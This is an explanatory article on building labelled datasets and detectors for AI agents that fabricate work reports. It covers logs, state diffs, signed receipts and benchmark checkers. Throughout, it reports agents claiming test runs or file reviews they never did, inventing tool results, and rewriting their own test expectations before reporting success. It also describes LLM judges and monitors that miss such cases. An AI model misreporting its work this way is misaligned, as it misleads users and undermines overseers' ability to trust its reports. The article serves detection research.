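# Ground-truth datasets for training and testing detectors of agent fabrications

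## Agent transcripts and what counts as a fabrication

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop, for example to search a mailbox, edit files or query a database. At the end, it writes a report for the person who set the task. The report is ordinary generated text, and it sometimes describes actions the agent never took or results no tool returned. Such a description is a fabrication. Researchers build detectors, which are programs that score a run for fabrication. To train or test a detector, they need runs where they already know whether the agent fabricated anything. The most trustworthy answers come from a record of the run kept by software outside the model, because a person who reads only the agent's account can believe the same false sentence the user did.

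### A run from request to report

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug in how a small program reads dates, and to make sure its 42 automated tests still pass. The harness is the software between the user and the model. It reads the model's output, executes its tool calls and returns the results. It passes the user's request to the model along with a list of tools for reading files, writing files and running commands.

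The model answers with a tool call, a short structured text that names the reading tool and the file `dates.py`. A language model produces only text, so nothing has happened to any file yet. The harness recognises the call, opens the file and appends its contents to the model's next input. The model then writes a second call containing a corrected version of the file, and the harness saves it and appends a confirmation. On the third pass, the model writes only a message saying that it has corrected the date handling and run the test suite, and that all 42 tests pass. Because the message contains no call, the harness ends the loop and shows the message to the user.

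The harness executed one read and one write but never ran the tests, so the sentence about the test suite is unsupported. A basic loop of this kind doesn't compare the final message with the earlier calls.

The run can leave three records. The transcript is the text as the model saw and wrote it, including the final message. The execution log is the harness's list of the calls it executed, with their arguments and outputs; here it has two entries. A state diff compares snapshots of the environment from before and after the run, and here it shows one changed file. The reliability of the log and the diff depends on how the harness records them, but they have an advantage over the transcript because the model did not write them. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) bases a fabrication checker on this separation. The model requests a call, the runtime (Basu's term for the harness)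 performs it, and only the runtime can issue the record that it took place.

### Documented cases

In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for running code, and invented more details to defend the claim when questioned.

Later models also show this behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the company's flagship model, describes a test on coding tasks that tracks misleading statements in the model's final response, including false reports of completed actions, tool access, verification and ongoing background work. At the highest reasoning effort, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements at about four times Astra's rate. A second, much simpler test gives the model a task that would normally require a web search, with the search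 tool unavailable, and counts the final messages that fail to acknowledge this. Sol failed about ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonest reports, and it ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage such reports in its own products. The ratios are therefore useful for comparing the two models but are very little guide to how often users encounter fabrications.

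*Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a more ordinary kind of task. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has an agent review a collection of code or text documents, then compares the agent's final report with the transcript. Across 12 agents and five scenarios, the agent left some files unopened in two-thirds of runs. In roughly four out of five of those runs, it did not tell the user, and often it claimed to have read everything. In runs where the agent overclaimed, it missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where it opened every file.

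Both the broken-search test and OverclaimBench count omissions as well as false statements, and a dataset builder has to decide whether to do the same. An agent that writes "I reviewed all 30 files" after opening 19 has reported actions it never took. If it instead lists its findings without mentioning the 11 files it didn't open, it has misled the user, but the record doesn't contradict any sentence in its report. Only the first case is a fabrication in the sense used here. The second may do just as much harm, but a detector that checks individual sentences will miss it.

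### Support and truth

Whether a sentence in a final report is supported by something the agent observed during the run is a separate question from whether the sentence is true. The two questions are easy to confuse because in a normal run they have the same answer. We can see how the answers can differ by taking the invented run and varying what happened before the agent wrote "the tests pass".

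Suppose first that the agent runs the tests, the harness returns 42 passes, and the program does work. The sentence is supported and true.

Now suppose the agent runs the tests and receives 42 passes, but the command tested an old, cached copy of the program. The corrected file fails two tests. The sentence is supported by the tool's output but false. The agent reported what it saw, and the error came from the tool.

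The agent never ran the tests in the original run. If its correction happens to be right, the user has a working program and the tests would pass, but the agent's claim that they pass is still unsupported and true only by luck.

If the correction is wrong, the same sentence is false as well as unsupported. The user then has a broken program and a reason not to check it.

A labeller who had only the state diffs from these runs would label the lucky fabrication honest. The diff shows that `dates.py` changed, and the tests pass when the labeller runs them on the final state. The honest run looks the same, because running a test suite may leave no trace in the files. A labeller who had only the execution logs would have the opposite problem, and couldn't see that the misled agent's program is broken. That agent's log contains a test command and an output of 42 passes, and its report matches both.

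Whether that last result is a mistake depends on what the label means. A claim is a fabrication if the agent had no support for it, so the log check was right to clear the misled agent. A false completion claim is a statement that the task is done when the final state shows that it is not, so it has to be checked against that state rather than the log. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies such claims under the name "false success", defined as a mismatch between the agent's claim of completion and the state of the environment. In the paper's example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the database has no record of this. The claim is a fabrication if the agent never issued the refund call, but not if the refund tool returned a success message and then failed to write to the database.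 The final state alone cannot show which happened. Anyone who trains a fabrication detector on labels from the final state will therefore mislabel some misled agents as fabricating and some unsupported claims that happen to be true as honest.

Whether a log supports a claim is almost equivalent to whether the claim is true when an agent is describing its own actions. The two differ most for claims about the world. "I ran the tests" is true exactly when the agent executed the command, and a complete log records every command the agent executed. Reports usually combine both kinds of claim, as in "I ran the tests and they pass", so a careful labeller splits the sentence and checks each part separately.

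Basu sorts an agent's claims by where they come from, using categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, and checks each kind differently. "Alice sent you 3 emails" reports a tool's output directly, so the count must match the log. "Alice seems worried about the deadline" is an inference, and the checker can confirm only that the emails it is based on exist. "No emails were found" requires that the search came back empty, and a forecast attributed to Reuters requires that the agent fetched a Reuters page. Comparisons have their own category, and a claim with no evidence of any kind is ungrounded. The claim about Alice's worry fits neither "supported" nor "unsupported", because no tool returned it but it may be a sound inference. Basu counts it as a hallucination when the agent presents it as something a tool returned. By the same standard, an agent that has run nothing may still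 write "this change should pass the tests".

### Error, fabrication and lie

An agent misled by false information makes an honest error if it accurately reports what it saw. So does an agent that misdiagnoses a bug and presents the diagnosis as its own conclusion. In a fabrication, the agent's report does not match the record of what it saw and did.

This definition does not depend on how the sentence came about. An agent that receives "41 passed, 1 failed" and reports 42 passes may only have misread a line, but the record does not support its report, so it falls in the same class as an agent that never ran the tests. Basu's benchmark labels the two separately, using "fabricated tool call" for a call that never happened and "count mismatch" for a misreported number. This seems better, since a detector could do well on one and badly on the other.

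A lie also requires that the model itself represent the statement as false. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the word this way on its Alignment Science Blog, where lying means generating statements that the model believes to be false. An agent that writes "I ran the tests" when it did not may represent internally that it did not run them. It may also write the sentence because reports on bug fixes usually contain one like it, without representing the matter either way. The execution log is identical in both cases, so it can establish that the report is a fabrication without settling whether it is a lie. Attributing beliefs to a model is itself difficult.

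Published evaluations do not always make this distinction. OpenAI classes its coding test as a test of deception, but the test tracks misleading statements, and a statement can mislead without the model representing it as false. OpenAI acknowledges in the same card that a monitor seeing only a model's actions may struggle to tell honest mistakes from strategic misbehaviour. The model's written reasoning might help, but it is less likely to contain incriminating information in Astra than in its predecessor.

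Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview distinguish the notions more clearly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that model's system card, lists the MASK benchmark, which measures whether pressure can make a model assert something it believes is false, and a separate measure of "input hallucinations", such as claiming to have tools it wasn't given. Mythos Preview had an honesty rate of 95.4% on MASK. That figure doesn't measure how often the model claims to have missing tools, and a good score on one measure is no reason to expect a good score on the other.

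Some cases fit neither description well. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. The answer may have been right, and the model need not have represented it internally as false. The model misreported its own confidence, which an execution log does not record.

### Detectors and how to score them

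The simplest detector is a rule that compares claims with the log, and Basu's checker mostly works this way. A rule needs no training, but it still needs testing to measure how many fabrications it misses and how many honest sentences it flags. Basu assembled 1,800 labelled scenarios for this purpose, 1,200 with a planted hallucination and 600 without one.

A text classifier, by contrast, learns only from labelled runs. Advani's simplest one learns which words and word pairs in a run go with false success. If the labels are systematically wrong, the classifier learns the same error.

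An LLM judge is a language model prompted to read a transcript and give a verdict. It needs no training examples, so people may be tempted to use it without testing it either. Advani tested five judges and found that they took confident closing language, which is common in false successes, as evidence that the task was complete.

An activation probe is a small classifier whose input is a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing text. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained one for each of three open models, using 2,411 tool-calling instances per model. To get labels, they removed the reference call from a recorded conversation, let the model produce its own, and marked that call as hallucinated if its function name or arguments differed from the reference. Their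 target is broader than fabrication because it includes wrong arguments, and the error occurs before the agent has reported anything. The closest item on their list to fabrication is "tool bypass", in which the model generates an output itself instead of calling the tool, but this is a fabrication only when the agent presents the output as the tool's.

Most detectors return a score, and AUROC is the usual measure of how well those scores rank runs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen run with a fabrication scores higher than a randomly chosen run without one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. On customer-service runs in Advani's study, no judge exceeded 0.65 at telling false successes from true ones with any prompt, while his lightweight classifiers reached 0.83 on tasks absent from their training data.

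A detector flags a run when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are positive, and recall is the share of positive runs that the detector flags. For the model Qwen-7B, Healy and colleagues report that a baseline method, which asks the model the same thing several times and checks whether the answers agree, had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.45. Almost every flag was correct, but the baseline missed more than half of the hallucinated calls. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, was still 0.94. The probe's recall equals its accuracy for all three models, which always happens when recall is averaged over both classes in proportion to their size. Its figures may therefore not be directly comparable with the baseline's.

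Kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Advani labelled failed runs automatically, by matching word patterns in the closing message, and then checked 200 of them by hand. The automatic labels marked half of these as false success and half as honest failure, meaning a run that fails and says so. The hand labels agreed with the automatic ones in 91.5% of cases. With an even split, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.83, which is high but a little under the 0.86 that Advani reports. The word patterns also labelled better than GPT-5, which agreed with the hand labels in only 83.5% of cases when prompted with the same runs and definitions.

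## Recording tool calls and changes of state

Suppose the agent that corrected `dates.py` ends with a longer report: "I ran the test suite, all 42 tests pass, and I committed the fix." No single record is enough to check all three claims. Besides the execution log and the state diff, a dataset builder can keep a lower-level trace of the machine activity that the tool calls start. Each of these records has gaps that can lead to wrong labels.

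### The execution log

A useful log records each tool call as the model wrote it and as the harness executed it, including the arguments of both, along with the raw output, the time and the exit code (the number a program returns when it stops, where 0 means success). The entry for the agent's test run would contain the command `pytest` (a common Python test runner), output ending in "42 passed", and exit code 0.

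The call a model writes usually matches the call that is executed, but the two can differ. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, changed one argument of an agent's first call after the model had written it, such as London to Manchester in a weather query, and logged both versions. A labeller who saw only the executed version would conclude that the agent had asked about the wrong city. Some harnesses also discard calls, so a call can appear in the transcript without having run.

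The raw output matters because agents often shorten it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a linter, a program that checks code for errors without running it, and filtered the output to one line: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent then reported "All clean." The line shows that the linter finished, but not that it found no errors. Exit codes can be lost in the same way. By default, most shells give the command `pytest | tail -1` the exit code of `tail`, which is 0 even when tests fail. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford gave their agents a shell tool that returns normal output, error output and exit code separately. Recording these three separately is a sensible minimum for a log as well.

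Logs are most useful for checking claims about the agent's own actions. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares each agent's final message with its command log and counts, among other things, runs in which the agent claims the tests pass without having run any. Logs can also show that an agent did what it claimed. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), parsed tool calls show that Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents, ran the test suite before the final message in all 288 steps examined. A check for invented test runs would therefore have found none, although the agents could still have misreported the results.

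A log is weaker evidence of what a call achieved. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, includes a case where the calls and the agent's answer look correct but the database holds a field of the wrong type, as if someone had stored the text "30" instead of the number 30. An evaluator can detect this error only by checking the stored data.

### The lower-level trace

One log entry can represent many operations. If the agent runs `make check`, the command may start a shell, which starts the test runner, which loads the program and opens dozens of files. Operating systems can record this activity in a lower-level trace, which lists each process that starts, each file it opens and each network connection it makes.

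The trace can reveal problems that don't appear in the log. For example, the misled agent's tests ran on a cached copy of the program. The file trace would show that the test process loaded that copy and never opened the corrected `dates.py`, so the labeller would know why the agent's report was wrong.

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) does not treat a coding agent's request for a check, or a running test process, as evidence that the target code ran. It therefore ties each piece of evidence to a particular version of the source, a particular check, and an observed operation at a known phase of the run. When calls run at the same time, it also requires an identifier for each call, because calls to the same function can't be matched to their results by name alone. Likewise, if an agent starts two test runs at once, a labeller reading the process trace needs process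 identifiers to tell which one failed.

Network records can test a claim such as "I checked the Reuters page." If the agent could reach the web only from the recorded machine, and that machine made no connections during the run, the claim is false. A connection to Reuters only weakly supports the claim, because encryption usually hides which page the agent requested. If the agent uses a search tool hosted by the model's provider, any connection to Reuters comes from the provider's computers and does not appear in the local trace.

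### State snapshots and their diff

A snapshot can be a full copy of the environment or only a summary of it. For a database, *Agent-Diff* (2026) defines the diff as everything inserted, deleted or updated across all tables. For files, *LegacyWorld* (2026) compares directory manifests, which list the files present, and hashes of the files' contents. A hash is a short string computed from data of any length. The same contents always produce the same hash, and different contents almost always produce different hashes, so a builder can detect a changed file without storing a full copy.

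*EVA-Bench* (2026) applies the same idea to whole databases. It writes the expected and final states in one fixed format, computes a hash of each, and returns a detailed diff only if the hashes differ. Without the fixed format, the same records in a different order would produce a different hash.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) scores every trial from the diff alone and ignores the agent's account. Before the experiment, the researchers injected known damage into each database engine and confirmed that the diff detected it. This check takes little effort and is worth copying, because a broken comparison that returns an empty diff would make it look as though the agent had done nothing.

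A snapshot also has to cover the place where the claimed change would be stored. Git, the version-control system most programmers use, stores commits in a separate directory from the working files, so a diff of the working files shows the change to `dates.py` whether or not the agent committed it. Checking the claim about the commit requires a snapshot that includes the repository's history.

A diff doesn't show who made a change, by what action or in what order. A log records those steps but not the state they produced. For example, the audit in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) covered every state-changing request that agents issued in more than 5,800 runs, along with the platform's responses, but, as the paper notes, not the final state of the environment.

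### The report, claim by claim

A labeller can split an agent's sentence into separate claims and check each against one or two records. For example, "All 42 tests pass" needs two rows, one for whether the agent saw all 42 tests pass and one for whether the program it delivered passes them.

| Part of the report | Record that settles it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "I ran the test suite" | Execution log, with the process trace if a script may have started the tests | No executed call or process that ran the tests |
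| "all 42 tests pass", as a report of what the agent saw | Raw output and exit code in the log | A different count, or a failure in the output |
| "all 42 tests pass", as a claim about the delivered program | A new run of the suite on the committed files | Any failure |
| "I committed" | Diff of the repository's history, with the log to show that the agent did it | No new commit, or a commit by someone else |
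| "the fix" | Contents of the commit, and a separate test of the original bug | A commit without the correction, or a bug that remains |

Many of these cases depend on the order of events. If the agent ran the tests, edited `dates.py` again and then committed, the log contains every action it reported, but the tests never covered the code it delivered. *AgentSWE* (2026), which has coding agents build other agents, found six unsupported reports on its building tasks. In four of them, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. Timestamps in the log, or a hash of the source at each test run, would catch this.

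The tests can also change. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes an agent writing a regular expression, a pattern for finding text. The agent decided that the expectation in one of its own tests was wrong, ran a new set "with correct expectations" and reported that all tests pass, but the benchmark's grader failed the result. The agent's report matched its output, so a check for fabrication would clear it. To catch the weakened test, a labeller has to compare the arguments of successive test commands or include the test files in the diff.

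### Signed receipts

A log can settle these claims only if nobody has tampered with it. Basu protects it by having the runtime issue a signed receipt for each tool call. The receipt contains a unique identifier, the tool's name, a hash of the input, a hash of the raw output, a count of results, extracted facts, the time, the duration and a signature. For the test run, the facts might be "passed: 42" and "failed: 0". The runtime extracts these facts by a fixed rule for each tool, so the model does not choose them.

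The signature is an HMAC, a hash computed from the receipt's fields and a secret key. Anyone with the key can recompute the signature and compare it with the one on the receipt. If a signed field has changed, the two will not match.

The model never has the key, so to forge a convincing entry in the runtime's ledger, it would have to guess a valid signature, which is practically impossible. The runtime gives it the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but not the full receipt. Suppose the agent never ran the tests and cites an invented identifier as evidence. The checker won't find that identifier in the ledger. If the agent instead cites the genuine receipt for its earlier file read, the checker will find it, but that receipt is for the wrong tool and contains no test results.

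Basu says the signature covers the result count, however, while the printed formula includes only the identifier, the tool name, the two hashes and the time. Under that formula, someone with access to the stored receipts could change the count or the extracted facts without invalidating the signature. The output hash would reveal the change only to someone who had kept the raw output and counted the results again. No field links a receipt to the previous one either, so someone could delete a whole receipt and leave the others valid. The design relies on the runtime to prevent missing entries by issuing exactly one receipt per call and keeping them all.

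A valid receipt proves that the runtime recorded a particular call and output, but not that the output was correct. On the benchmark Basu built alongside the receipts, claims in the highest trust category were wrong 1.3% of the time, mostly because the tool had returned data containing an error. A receipt also doesn't rule out a misleading paraphrase or a bad inference from a genuine result, and it offers no protection if someone steals the key.

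An ordinary, unsigned log is enough for many datasets. If the agent works in a sealed container and the harness writes the log outside it, the agent cannot alter an entry, so a signature adds little. Signatures matter more when the agent has a shell on the machine that stores the log, or when other people handle the log before it is labeled.

### How τ²-bench and AppWorld compare final states

τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench, are widely used benchmarks that simulate customer service and check the final state of the database. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote each simulated customer's instructions so that the company's policy allows only one outcome, and annotated the database writes that lead to it. An agent passes the check only if its final database is identical to the one those writes produce.

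In one of their tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle. The agent may look up any number of orders, because reads don't alter the database, but the return must be its only write. The check fails if the return is missing or if the agent makes a second, unrequested return, so the comparison catches unintended changes without a separate rule for them. It does not cover the steps the agent took. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could process the return without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the policy but leaves the database in the same state.

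Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, list five possible criteria, and each task uses a subset:

- the database check;
- assertions about the final state, such as whether the phone has service;
- required information in the agent's replies;
- required actions in the record of the conversation;
- statements in ordinary language about what happened, for example that the agent diagnosed the cause.

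*SpeechGym* (2026), a training environment for voice agents that reuses this evaluator, describes the calculation. For the database check, the evaluator replays the reference actions on a fresh copy of the environment and compares the result with the agent's database. It scores each criterion 0 or 1 and multiplies the scores to get the total. The total can therefore be 0 even when the database is right, for example because the agent left a confirmation number out of its reply. A builder who wants labels for the state alone should use the database score instead of the total.

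In the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, the simulated customer also has tools, for instance to turn off airplane mode on a simulated phone, and the evaluator uses only assertion functions. One task might start with airplane mode on and end with an assertion that the phone is connected. Assertions allow several routes to a working phone, whereas an exact comparison would require a single correct end state. However, an unrelated change passes unless one of the assertions covers it.

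AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, falls between these approaches. Its tests examine changes to the database rather than requiring one complete end state. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes the tests for a task that creates payment requests. They check which tables changed and whether the new requests match the expected ones. An agent that edits or deletes an existing request fails, even if its new requests are correct.

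Abrich tested these checks by editing correct runs on 48 tasks. Some edits omitted work or wrote a wrong value, and one wrote nothing while claiming success. AppWorld rejected all 168 runs of these kinds. But in 2 of the 16 task templates, the tests did not count new records, so a run that repeated a correct write also passed. A labeller who relied on those tests would judge an agent accurate if it made four requests but reported three. When each template had a rule setting the exact number of new records, the tests rejected every duplicate and still accepted the correct runs.

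Each task in Agent-Diff lists the expected changes and how many records each should affect. A run fails if it makes any other change, except to fields such as timestamps that differ on every run.

### Where the records fail

Comparing an app's data before and after a run doesn't show what the agent read, so an agent's claim to have searched a mailbox can be checked only with a log or trace. The comparison can also miss writes, such as a record the agent creates and then deletes. AppWorld keeps a counter for each table that goes up whenever a row is added, changed or removed. Abrich used these counters instead of comparing only the start and end states, because they would register both the creation and the deletion.

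A diff can also include changes the agent didn't make. In Gurram's benchmark, simulated sessions running at the same time share one calendar store. An appointment that appears during a run may belong to another session, and the same call can return different results depending on what the other sessions have done. The telecom tasks in τ²-bench have two actors by design, so the customer may have restored a connection, not the agent. The usual remedy is to isolate the runs. Agent-Diff gives each task its own sandbox, and Kaynar and colleagues create a fresh directory for each run. Where isolation isn't possible, a labeller has to match each change in the diff to a call in the log.

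A snapshot taken too early can make an honest report look false, because an order may appear in a shop's database several seconds after the agent submits it. For tasks that involve carts and orders, the evaluators in *OS-Omni* (2026) check the state repeatedly until it stops changing, then compare it with the goal.

If a checker reads the database only after a run ends, something may already have overwritten the evidence. The original τ-bench scoring function resets the database to compute the reference outcome and never restores the agent's version. This is harmless in the benchmark's own runner, which uses the returned score and doesn't read the database again. But the harness described in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) scored each run separately after the session ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself. It recorded 4,194 passes on the database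 check in 4,320 runs. When Chen replayed the agents' calls on clean databases, only 2,883 passed. The other 1,311 runs had been labeled as passes even though they left the database in the wrong state. The faulty setup also passed a run Chen constructed in which the agent makes no changes to the database and says goodbye. Every state checker should be tested on a run like this before anyone uses it to label data.

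A log can miss some of an agent's actions. If a shell command starts a script that sends an email, the log will contain the command but not the email. An agent may also run on a service that makes the tool calls itself. Basu acknowledges that the runtime cannot issue receipts in that case, and proposes other checks, such as fetching the pages the agent cites and repeating its calculations. These checks can show that a claim is true or false, but not that the agent did the work it reported, since a page may exist even if the agent never opened it.

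When a tool's output is truncated, the log should keep both the complete output and the version the model received, and mark where the cut occurred. A labeller who sees only the complete output may accuse the agent of hiding a failure it never saw. Nobody can check a claim about the missing part if the log keeps only the shortened version. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) includes instructions telling an agent that its environment cuts long command outputs in the middle, so it should never assume that it has seen everything. In the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, a shortened result can also look like a success, with no error to alert the agent.

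### When a missing entry proves that nothing was done

A log with no test command proves that the agent invented its test run only if every route by which the agent could have run the tests passes through the recorder, the recorder writes an entry for every attempt, and the agent cannot change or delete the entries. The log must also cover the whole run, including background jobs and any other agents it delegated work to. It is safer to write each entry before the call starts and complete it afterwards, because a harness that crashes during a call may otherwise leave no entry for an action that took effect.

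The labeller also has to recognise the action in the log. A search for `pytest` will miss a test suite started with `make check` or from inside a script. In the original run with `dates.py`, the log contains only one read and one write, so the agent cannot have run the tests if the harness is its only way to run a command. But if a log contains a call to an unfamiliar script, the labeller needs to check the script's contents or a process trace before calling the report fabricated.

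When the condition fails and no other record supplies the missing information, the correct label is "unknown". Chen describes an audit by Gao and Zhou that sorts benchmark records into pass, fail and unknown, and reports the score as a range. A fabrication dataset can do the same. If 12 of 100 runs contain a proven fabrication and there is too little evidence to label another 8, the share of runs with a fabrication is between 12% and 20%.

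## Checking reported actions and tool results against the log

A labeller with a complete log can check an agent's report one claim at a time. Suppose a travel-planning agent ends its run with this message: "I compared three hotels. The cheapest costs €318 for three nights, about $350, and none of them serves breakfast." Its log shows one search, which returned three hotels with nightly rates of €106, €121 and €134. The search output doesn't mention breakfast, and the agent never looked up an exchange rate.

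### The labelling procedure

The procedure takes the report and the log, and labels each claim supported, unsupported or undecidable.

1. Extract the claims. Split the report into statements that a log could confirm or refute. For each one, note the action or result, the object it concerns, any value, and whether the agent presents it as something it observed or as its own conclusion. Leave out plans and opinions.
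2. Find the matching call. Look for an executed call that used the right tool on the right object before the agent wrote the claim. A call that the model wrote but the harness never ran does not count.
3. If no call matches, label the claim unsupported, provided the log would have recorded the action. If the agent could have acted without leaving an entry, label it undecidable.
4. If a call matches, put the reported value and the raw output into the same format and compare them. If they agree, label the claim supported.
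5. If they differ, try to derive the reported value from the log with a short list of permitted operations, such as sums, counts, rounding and unit conversions. Label the claim supported if the derivation works and all its inputs come from tool outputs or the user's request.
6. Label any remaining claim unsupported, or undecidable if the relevant output is missing from the log.

A run contains a fabrication if at least one claim about an action or a tool result is unsupported. If none of these claims is unsupported but at least one is undecidable, the run's label is "unknown".

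In the hotel report, the search output supports the comparison of three hotels. The figure of €318 is not in the log, but it is three times €106, so it passes step 5. The dollar price is harder to judge because exchange rates change and the agent had no source for one, whereas a fixed conversion, such as kilometres to miles, needs no evidence. A dataset builder has to decide in advance whether "about" is enough to mark the dollar price as an estimate. The breakfast claim may be true, but it is unsupported because the output has no information about breakfast. An empty result from a search for hotels with breakfast would have supported it.

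### Finding the claims

Code can do most of steps 2 to 6 because a log has a fixed structure. Step 1 requires reading prose, so only about half of the labeling is mechanical, and errors in step 1 carry through to the final label.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses fixed text patterns to decide whether an agent ran tests and whether it claimed success. When a second, independent implementation applied the same rules, the share of requests in which the agent ran tests changed only from 99.7% to 100%, but a measure that also depends on whether the agent claimed success fell from 61.3% to 56.3%. Claims of success are harder to detect with fixed patterns because agents word them in many ways and can qualify them in the next sentence, whereas test commands have only a few common forms.

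A language model handles varied wording better but makes errors of its own. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used one to extract claims from the final messages of real coding sessions, then matched the claims to the log with rules where they could. If a claim named a file or a command, they looked for the first log entry whose target contained that name. If the agent said it had not touched a file, they checked that no such entry existed. Taken literally, the first rule would match "I fixed `config.py`" to an earlier call that only read the file, so a stricter matcher should also compare the type of action.

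The rules settled 45.2% of the verdicts, and a model decided nearly all the rest. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also coded 99 claims by hand. They labeled 36 as supported, while the model labeled 66 as supported, including 37 of the 63 that they rejected. Kappa works out to about 0.19, which is little better than chance. They report the resulting rate of unsupported claims but draw no conclusion from it. Checking only whether the model's answers were well formed would have revealed almost no problems, since only five of more than 35,000 extractions failed to parse.

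Extraction can also add claims the agent never made. In a separate check on the agents' stated plans, 33 of the 171 steps the model listed were not in the text. If the same happens with a report, the labeller will search the log for the added action, find nothing and record a fabrication.

Basu has the agent do part of the reading by tagging each of its claims with a category and the receipt that supports it. Between 85% and 92% of responses complied, depending on the model. The checker treats the rest as having no evidence, and an agent can mislead it by tagging an inference as a tool result. The checker caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, even though it only has to look up a receipt for these. The lookup is exact, so the misses probably arose in connecting the text to a receipt.

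Another option is to give the model narrower questions. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) first uses a program to read the structured fields of a run, such as prices and dates, and a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about the rest. A theorem prover then combines these facts into a verdict. This prevents errors in the final reasoning, but if the model extracts a wrong fact, the prover will derive a wrong verdict from it. The method's accuracy figures should also be read with caution, because the reference labels came from a majority vote of three language models, one of which, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the judge in the main comparison.

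Whatever the extraction method, a person should check a sample of its output for both invented and missed claims. Reviewing only the positives takes less work and is still useful. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, a review of 15 provisional flags for overclaiming confirmed 13 and overturned two. But reviewing positives finds only false alarms, so a dataset that treats every unflagged run as honest also needs an estimate of how many cases were missed.

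### Comparing values

The same value can be written in different ways. Chinese, for example, groups large numbers in units of ten thousand, and Basu's checker sometimes misread numbers written this way when comparing them with ordinary numerals. Basu gives this as the reason the checker's detection rate was lower in Chinese (88.7%) than in English (92.8%).

Checking an answer's numbers against the log is also unreliable if the check ignores what each number refers to. Gurram tested a monitor that withholds any answer containing a number found in no tool output. It withheld 62 of GPT-4o-mini's answers. In a control arm without the monitor, the same model got only 24% of those 62 tasks wrong, compared with 56% of all tasks, so the monitor did worse than withholding answers at random. One reason was that it treated list numbering and parts of dates as reported values.

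A reported value can also match a tool output that contains no usable information. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an account query that returns a success status and the balance "#Zx!!". An agent that reports a balance of $4,182.30 has invented it, but a reported balance of "#Zx!!" would count as supported under step 4 because it matches the output. The paper labels both as fabrications because neither agent had evidence of a balance. That definition is wider than the one used here, so a builder who combines such labels with others should keep copied values in a separate class. The paper also gives separate labels to agents that report the value with a warning and to agents that decline but invent a reason, such as a privacy policy. To check an invented reason, the labeller needs a description of what the tool can do as well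 as its output.

An LLM judge is most likely to go wrong at step 5. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven judge models whether argument values in tool calls were correct, which requires much the same comparison as checking a value in a report. They set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of all correct values. On one benchmark, the judges accepted correct values whose source was missing from their shortened input 56 to 81 percentage points less often than correct values they could see. Missing text does not fully explain the errors, because the judges also accepted correct default values 14 to 51 points less often on another benchmark, where nothing was cut and the tool's description stated the default.

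The judges also tended to accept any value they could see. When Ma and colleagues hid the source of the correct value and left a wrong value visible, the judges ranked the wrong value higher. To correct this, the researchers had a separate model read the full history, without seeing the value under review, and write down what the value should be and where it comes from. On the test with hidden sources, this raised AUROC from chance or below to at least 0.98. A labeller can do the same by calculating the price of three nights before looking at the price in the report.

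A judge may also approve a true statement that the agent never checked. In *AgentLTL* (2026), agents answer questions about code repositories, and a judge that sees the tool calls can still draw on what it learned in training about how common libraries are laid out. The paper's mechanical score lists each name in the answer that doesn't appear in the tool results, without using any such knowledge.

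### Gaps, contradictions and undecidable claims

An unsupported claim may contradict the log or merely go beyond it. *AgentSWE* counts a report as unsupported only if the records contradict it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* also counts claims that go further than the evidence, although a missing test alone does not make a claim unsupported. Suppose an agent tests a web service with one request and reports that it handles many at once. Only the second rule would count that claim. Two datasets built from the same runs could therefore have quite different rates of unsupported claims. A separate field for contradictions would let users apply either rule.

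Under the wider rule, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37%) of 435 randomly sampled reports from real coding sessions. The category includes faulty technical explanations and fixes that the agent wrongly believed to work, so 37% is not a fabrication rate. One author labelled the reports and another verified the labels, so there is no second, independent set of labels for calculating kappa.

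The same study also examined 395 claims that agents had retracted after a user challenged them. For 56 of these, the records were not enough to determine the state of the work at the time. The retraction alone doesn't establish that the original claim was false, because the same model wrote both, and it wrote the retraction under pressure from a user.

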